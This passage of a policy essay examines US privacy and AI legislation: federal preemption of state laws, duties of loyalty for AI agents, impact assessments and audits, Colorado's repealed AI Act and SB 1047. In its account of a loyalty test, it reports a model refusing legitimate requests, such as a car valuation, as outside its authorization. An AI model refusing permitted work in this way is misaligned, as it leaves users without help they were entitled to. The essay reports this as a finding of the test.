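Fitzgerald replies that the consensus among states is changing. Maryland, Oregon and Virginia have banned the sale of some or all kinds of sensitive data. The SECURE Data Act would override those bans, along with any other state law that "relates to" its provisions. She lists privacy laws in 21 states and data breach notification laws in all 50 among the laws at risk. Courts have read such clauses broadly, though they may spare laws with only a remote connection to the federal one. Fitzgerald concludes that a weak federal law would be worse than none.

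She also doubts that consent will protect sensitive data. In January 2026, TikTok showed users a notice about new terms that covered location data and advertising. The notice had no "disagree" button, so people had to accept or delete the app. The bill would not require companies to request the data they need separately from the data they merely want.

The case for one national rule is stronger than the case for this particular rule. Congress could also spare companies from complying with many different laws by applying the ADPPA's test nationwide. The number of states that chose the weaker wording shows that legislators can pass it, but is little evidence that it protects anyone. ITIF's better argument is therefore about cost, but ITIF gives no figure for what a strict rule would cost.

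Evidence that could settle the question is scarce. The 2024 paper *Data Minimization in the United States' Emerging Privacy Landscape*, from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, part of a law firm, is subtitled an "Exploration of Potential Effects." Maryland offers the best test of a strict rule, but no enforcement action or study of measured effects has turned up. The law is very new and does not apply to processing before April 1, 2026 (Burstein and Del Priore, 2025, *Three Compliance Curve Balls to Watch Under Maryland's Comprehensive Privacy Law (MODPA)*). Until April 2027, the attorney general must consider giving companies 60 days to fix a violation. After that, fines of up to $10,000 per violation, or $25,000 for repeat violations (Langham, 2026), may produce clearer evidence.

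Fitzgerald does offer evidence on enforcement from Illinois, which lets people sue over misuse of biometric data. Such lawsuits led the facial recognition company Clearview AI to stop selling its system to private companies. This supports a private right of action, which the SECURE Data Act lacks. It is weaker evidence for minimization, because the Illinois law works largely through notice and consent. ITIF fears that private suits would bring many baseless claims and deter companies from offering new products.

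### The June 2026 hearing

A House subcommittee held a hearing on the SECURE Data Act on June 3, 2026. The subcommittee's Republican chair, Gus Bilirakis, said that a patchwork of state laws confused businesses and left many Americans unprotected. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the full committee, objected that the bill would stop Maryland from protecting its residents against the sale of sensitive data. The two men had introduced the ADPPA together in 2022.

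Some Republicans had doubts about consent, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Kat Cammack wanted companies to get a clear opt-in before sharing people's data. Cliff Bentz said he often scrolls quickly through policies and clicks "yes", and questioned what real consent looks like online. Fitzgerald, testifying for EPIC, said minimization works only if it actually limits what data companies can collect and how they can use it.

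On the same day, Maryland's attorney general joined a coalition of 18 attorneys general and state agencies opposing the bill (Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Opposes Federal Legislation That Would Weaken State Privacy Protections* (2026)). In June, the legislative tracker LegiScan still listed the bill as referred to two House committees, with no amendments on file (LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026)). Unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

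## Applying the same ideas to AI: loyal agents, impact assessments, audits and duties of care

A disclosure about an AI system protects people only if they can understand it and act on it. A job applicant who learns that software ranked her 212th of 400 cannot tell whether the ranking was fair, and she cannot ask the employer to use different software. Hartzog argued in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2023), written for a Senate subcommittee, that transparency, bias testing, ethical principles and individual control are "half-measures". He considers them all necessary but warned that lawmakers could adopt them and think they had done enough. He was equally wary of relying on audits and assessments alone, because companies had turned similar requirements in privacy law into box-checking. He called for duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality, and outright bans on the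 most dangerous uses.

After the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley asked how to stop companies that develop language models from exploiting people's data. In a reply from the Cordell Institute at Washington University in St. Louis (2023), Hartzog, Richards and Ryan Durrie wrote that rules based on transparency and consent would be "doomed to fail". They recommended the same combination of a general loyalty duty and specific rules that they had proposed for privacy law, with stronger duties the more exposed people are to a model. AI agents carry out multistep tasks such as comparing and buying goods, and may hold a user's passwords, bank details and messages, so by that measure they call for some of the strongest duties.

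### Loyal agents

Agents also make disclosure less useful. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, that users may never see the options an agent rejected. The agent may even accept a website's terms and conditions without anyone reading them or clicking "I agree".

Senator Mark Warner's proposed answer is the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June 2026. It is partly a competition measure. Online platforms with more than 50 million US customers would have to let people appoint an outside agent to shop, post or change settings for them. In return, the agent would owe its user a set of duties. It would have to:

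- keep the user's data reasonably private and secure
- avoid benefiting itself to the user's detriment, causing the user foreseeable harm, or departing from the user's directions or reasonable expectations
- collect, use and share data only as reasonably necessary for the delegated task, and never for advertising, profiling or sale
- act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person
- keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request
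- hand its authority to another agent only with the user's specific permission, and only if that agent owes the same duties.

No contract, terms of service or user consent could waive these duties. A company could not lower a user's "reasonable expectations" through its terms either, because any term that conflicts with the duties would be disregarded under the draft. Companies offering agents would have to register with the FTC, which could remove them from the register for violations. The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines.

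The draft is less clear about who has to be loyal. It places the duties on the agent, which it defines as software, but any commission would go to the company offering the agent. That company must take "reasonable measures" to make the agent comply, and a "pattern or practice" of violations counts against the company. A court would probably treat a payment to the company as a benefit to its agent, but the company could dispute that reading, or argue that a single bad purchase was an error its reasonable measures had missed.

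Genasci Smith and colleagues would place the duty directly on the developer that trained the model and the deployer that offers the agent to users, because software is not a legal person and has no assets to pay a judgment. They also doubt that courts would impose the duty without a new law, because the ordinary law of agency requires the person being served to control the agent's actions. Their proposal applies only while an agent is acting on a user's behalf, and would start in health care and finance, where companies already owe duties to patients and clients as well as to shareholders.

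They propose four obligations. Companies would disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, and would not let it steer users toward their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine users' interests. They would use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to another use. They would also need the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions.

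The exception for consent makes the third obligation weaker than Warner's draft, which bans secondary commercial uses outright. A deployer could ask during sign-up for permission to use the data for advertising.

### The dearer hotel

The brief's example is a travel agent that books a more expensive affiliated hotel without telling the user about cheaper, better-reviewed alternatives. Suppose a traveller asks for a well-reviewed room near a conference for up to $250 a night. The agent books a $240 room at a hotel that pays the deployer a commission, and does not mention a better-reviewed hotel next door for $190.

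If the law required only disclosure, the deployer could comply by adding a line under the booking saying that it earns commissions from some hotels. The traveller would learn of the conflict of interest, but not that it had cost her $50 a night, unless she repeated the search she had delegated.

Under a duty of loyalty, the booking is a breach even with that line, as the map app's paid detour was. The breach could be difficult to prove. Warner's draft requires records of the actions an agent takes, and a hotel the agent considered and rejected might not appear in them. If the affiliated hotel cost only $10 more and was two streets closer to the conference, a single booking would prove little. An investigator would have to compare thousands of bookings to see whether the agent chose affiliated hotels more often than similar ones that paid nothing.

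Data minimization would probably not prevent the booking, just as it would not have prevented the detour. But it would stop the agent from checking her bank balance to estimate how much she would be willing to pay, and stop the deployer from keeping trip details for advertising.

Few travellers would sue over $150 for a three-night stay, even if they discovered the cheaper hotel. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore consider private lawsuits insufficient and want companies to report harmful incidents, including bookings like this one, to the FTC. Self-reporting would work better for malfunctions than for deliberate steering, which a company has little reason to disclose.

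The brief argues more convincingly that companies have an incentive to steer users than that they already do. Its main example is Amazon's shopping agent, which can buy from competing websites. Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives, so outsiders cannot easily find out whether the agent favours Amazon's.

### Testing an agent for loyalty

A company could also promise loyalty by contract, without a law requiring it. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, a project commissioned by Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, Greenwood (2026) reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none accepted duties of loyalty. He argues that companies building agents on top of these models could accept such duties and use them to compete for customers. Companies that supply software to law firms already accept similar obligations,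 because a lawyer who used a supplier without them could endanger the confidentiality of client communications. Consumers have no comparable leverage, which may be why their terms contain no such promise.

Greenwood also built a test of whether an agent keeps such promises, using 40 scenarios involving consumers and seven involving businesses. He gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a set of fiduciary duties and a user's authorizations, such as a $200 limit per purchase. Seven automated checks tested for specific behaviour, such as asking for confirmation before buying, and a second AI model judged whether each response met the duties as a whole.

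The model passed the confirmation check in all 47 scenarios. The AI judge passed the model in all seven business scenarios and in 33 of the 40 consumer ones. In the seven failures, the model refused requests it should have carried out. When asked for the market value of a 2018 Honda Civic, for example, it replied that valuations were outside its authorization, although the user had restricted only purchases. An agent warned heavily about its duties may become too cautious to be useful.

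The results provide much less evidence about conflicts of interest. Only three scenarios presented the model with a conflict that the automated check could assess, and the model passed all three. An earlier version of the test also counted scenarios with no conflict as passes, an error Greenwood corrected. The test covers single written replies, with no real purchases and no attempts to trick the model. Most importantly, the model had instructions to be loyal, so the test cannot show how often deployers design agents to favour a partner, as in the hotel example. Regulators could still use the same method on commercial agents by introducing a commission and checking whether the recommendation changes.

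### Reasonable care and how to check it

A duty of loyalty addresses companies that profit at their users' expense. Many AI harms come instead from carelessness, as when an employer buys a hiring tool that scores women lower because it was trained on the records of a mostly male workforce. The employer gains nothing from the error, so a duty of care fits better than a duty of loyalty, and it could bind both the developer and the employer.

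An impact assessment and an audit can help show whether an employer met its duty. Once the employer has recorded a risk in its assessment, it can hardly claim later that the harm was unforeseeable. An outside auditor can then test whether the hiring tool performs as the employer believes. Without a duty, both have limited force, because the employer could record that its tool disadvantages women and keep using it, much as companies could have done under the algorithm assessments in the ADPPA. If the law imposed a duty but required neither, a rejected applicant would have to prove carelessness inside a system she cannot examine.

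### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado combined a duty of care with assessments in its AI Act of 2024, the first comprehensive state law on the development and use of AI systems. The act required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. High-risk systems were those that helped make important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. Deployers had to assess each system every year and after any substantial change, and developers had to give them the information to do it. A company that met these requirements would be presumed to have used reasonable care unless the attorney general, who alone could enforce the act, proved otherwise.

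The act's supporters argued that people can't easily tell when software discriminates against them. An applicant sees her own rejection but not other applicants' scores, so someone with access to the whole system has to look for the pattern. The presumption also gave companies a practical answer to the complaint that "reasonable care" is too vague to follow.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act but wrote to legislators that he feared a complicated compliance regime and a patchwork of state laws that would hold back new technology. He also objected that the act would regulate the results of using AI regardless of whether anyone intended to discriminate. Technology companies and smaller businesses raised similar concerns about cost. Legislators first postponed the act from February to June 2026, then repealed and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect.

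The new law replaces the duty of care and the annual assessments with notices and explanations to the people affected. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe it as narrowing companies' obligations to transparency and limiting consumer rights. A rejected applicant may learn that software played a part in the decision and why it counted against her, which she can use to correct an error such as a wrong employment date. But if the tool rejects qualified women at twice the rate of qualified men, she will not learn that from the explanation, and no one has to check for it.

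The 2024 act was repealed before it took effect, so the repeal is mainly evidence that such a law is hard to sustain politically. No one knows what compliance would have cost or how much discrimination the assessments would have found.

### What existing audit and assessment laws have achieved

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of hiring algorithms since 2023. Covered employers must have an independent auditor test the tool each year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants that they use the tool. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

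In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do, so an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. *Null Compliance* also notes that an employer with a bad audit result has reason not to publish it.

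City enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city relied largely on complaints and received only two in two years. Applicants who do not know that an algorithm rejected them rarely complain. These figures are strong evidence against an audit law that lets companies decide whether it covers them and relies on complaints for enforcement. They are less informative about audits with a clear scope, a standard to pass and an active regulator.

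*Against AI Half Measures*, an essay by Hartzog, Richards and colleagues, argues that unbiased systems can still threaten vulnerable people. A tool that infers job applicants' moods equally well for every race would pass a bias audit, and employers might then use it more widely.

Assessments also face a constitutional obstacle. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 required online services likely to attract children to assess whether a new feature could expose children to harmful content or contacts, and to plan how to reduce the risk, before launching it. In August 2024, in a suit brought by the trade group NetChoice, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to give opinions about what might harm children and pressed them to restrict lawful content. The court contrasted the requirement with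 a rule that businesses report purely factual information about the privacy requests they receive.

For AI, an assessment that reports a hiring tool's selection rates is closer to the factual rule, while one that requires a chatbot company to judge which answers might harm teenagers is closer to the requirement the court rejected. Legislators can reduce the risk of rejection by requiring measurements wherever possible, but some of the harms they worry about most, such as manipulation, are hard to describe without giving an opinion.

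### Duties of care for the most powerful models

California's SB 1047, the most ambitious state proposal for a duty of care, would have made developers of models costing more than $100 million to train take reasonable care against "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Developers would have needed a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down and, from 2026, a yearly outside audit. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that it covered large, expensive models even when companies used them for harmless tasks, but left out smaller models that could be just as dangerous. Supporters thought that the companies building the most capable models were best placed to prevent a catastrophe and could afford the precautions. As in Colorado, legislators then turned to disclosure. SB 53, which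 Newsom signed in 2025, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

The idea returned in Congress in September 2026, when Senate negotiators debated a duty for developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026). Under the proposal, the government could block the release of some models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Senators also considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The public would then not have to wait for a disaster and a lawsuit to learn whether a company had been careful.

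Before the draft's text was published, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that it would also override state AI laws and that negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests. The talks had stalled by September 29. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, said that without a bipartisan agreement any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

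Democrats then won both houses of Congress, and attention moved to the session that begins in January 2027. Senate Democrats were debating how to establish guardrails quickly (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026). Chris Van Hollen, who is running for majority leader, proposed mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks their products create (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*, 2026). These are still plans, and President Trump could veto any resulting bill.

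### Harm to people who never used the system

A perfectly loyal agent can still harm other people. If a user asks for a good table on Saturday night, the agent might book six restaurants and cancel five of them an hour before dinner, which would please the user but hurt the restaurants. Warner's draft would let a platform cut off agents that repeatedly facilitate fraudulent or malicious activity, but the agent's own duties are to its user. A job applicant rejected by a hiring tool is in a similar position to the restaurants, because the tool serves the employer's interests.

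Balkin recognized this limit in *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2017). He argued that a company using algorithms owes fiduciary duties to its own customers and users, and a separate duty to the public not to commit "algorithmic nuisance". The term comes from the law that lets people sue over a neighbour's smoke or noise. That law can stop a factory owner from making neighbours bear the harm the business causes, even if the owner has no contract with them and doesn't intend the harm. In Balkin's view, companies likewise should not make strangers bear the harm caused by their automated decisions. Like Genasci Smith and colleagues, he places the duty on the people and companies behind the software, because the software has no intentions that could be judged.

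The comparison is useful for harms that build up. If one employer rejects an applicant with a low score, the damage to her may be small. If most employers in her field buy similar scores, she may be unable to find work anywhere, although no single employer has done anything unusual. A duty of care is poorly suited to this problem, because each employer can argue that its own precautions were reasonable and that she could have applied elsewhere. Nuisance law already deals with harm from many sources, such as smoke from many chimneys.

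Lost opportunity is harder to measure than smoke, however. A court would have to decide how much is too much, and how to divide responsibility among the employers and the company that sold them the scores. It would also have to weigh the harm against the benefits of faster or more consistent hiring, so the standard would be at least as open-ended as a duty of loyalty. The applicant could not collect the evidence herself, and a regulator would need results from many employers. Balkin's duty to the public therefore depends on the kind of assessments and audits that Colorado abandoned and New York has struggled to enforce.
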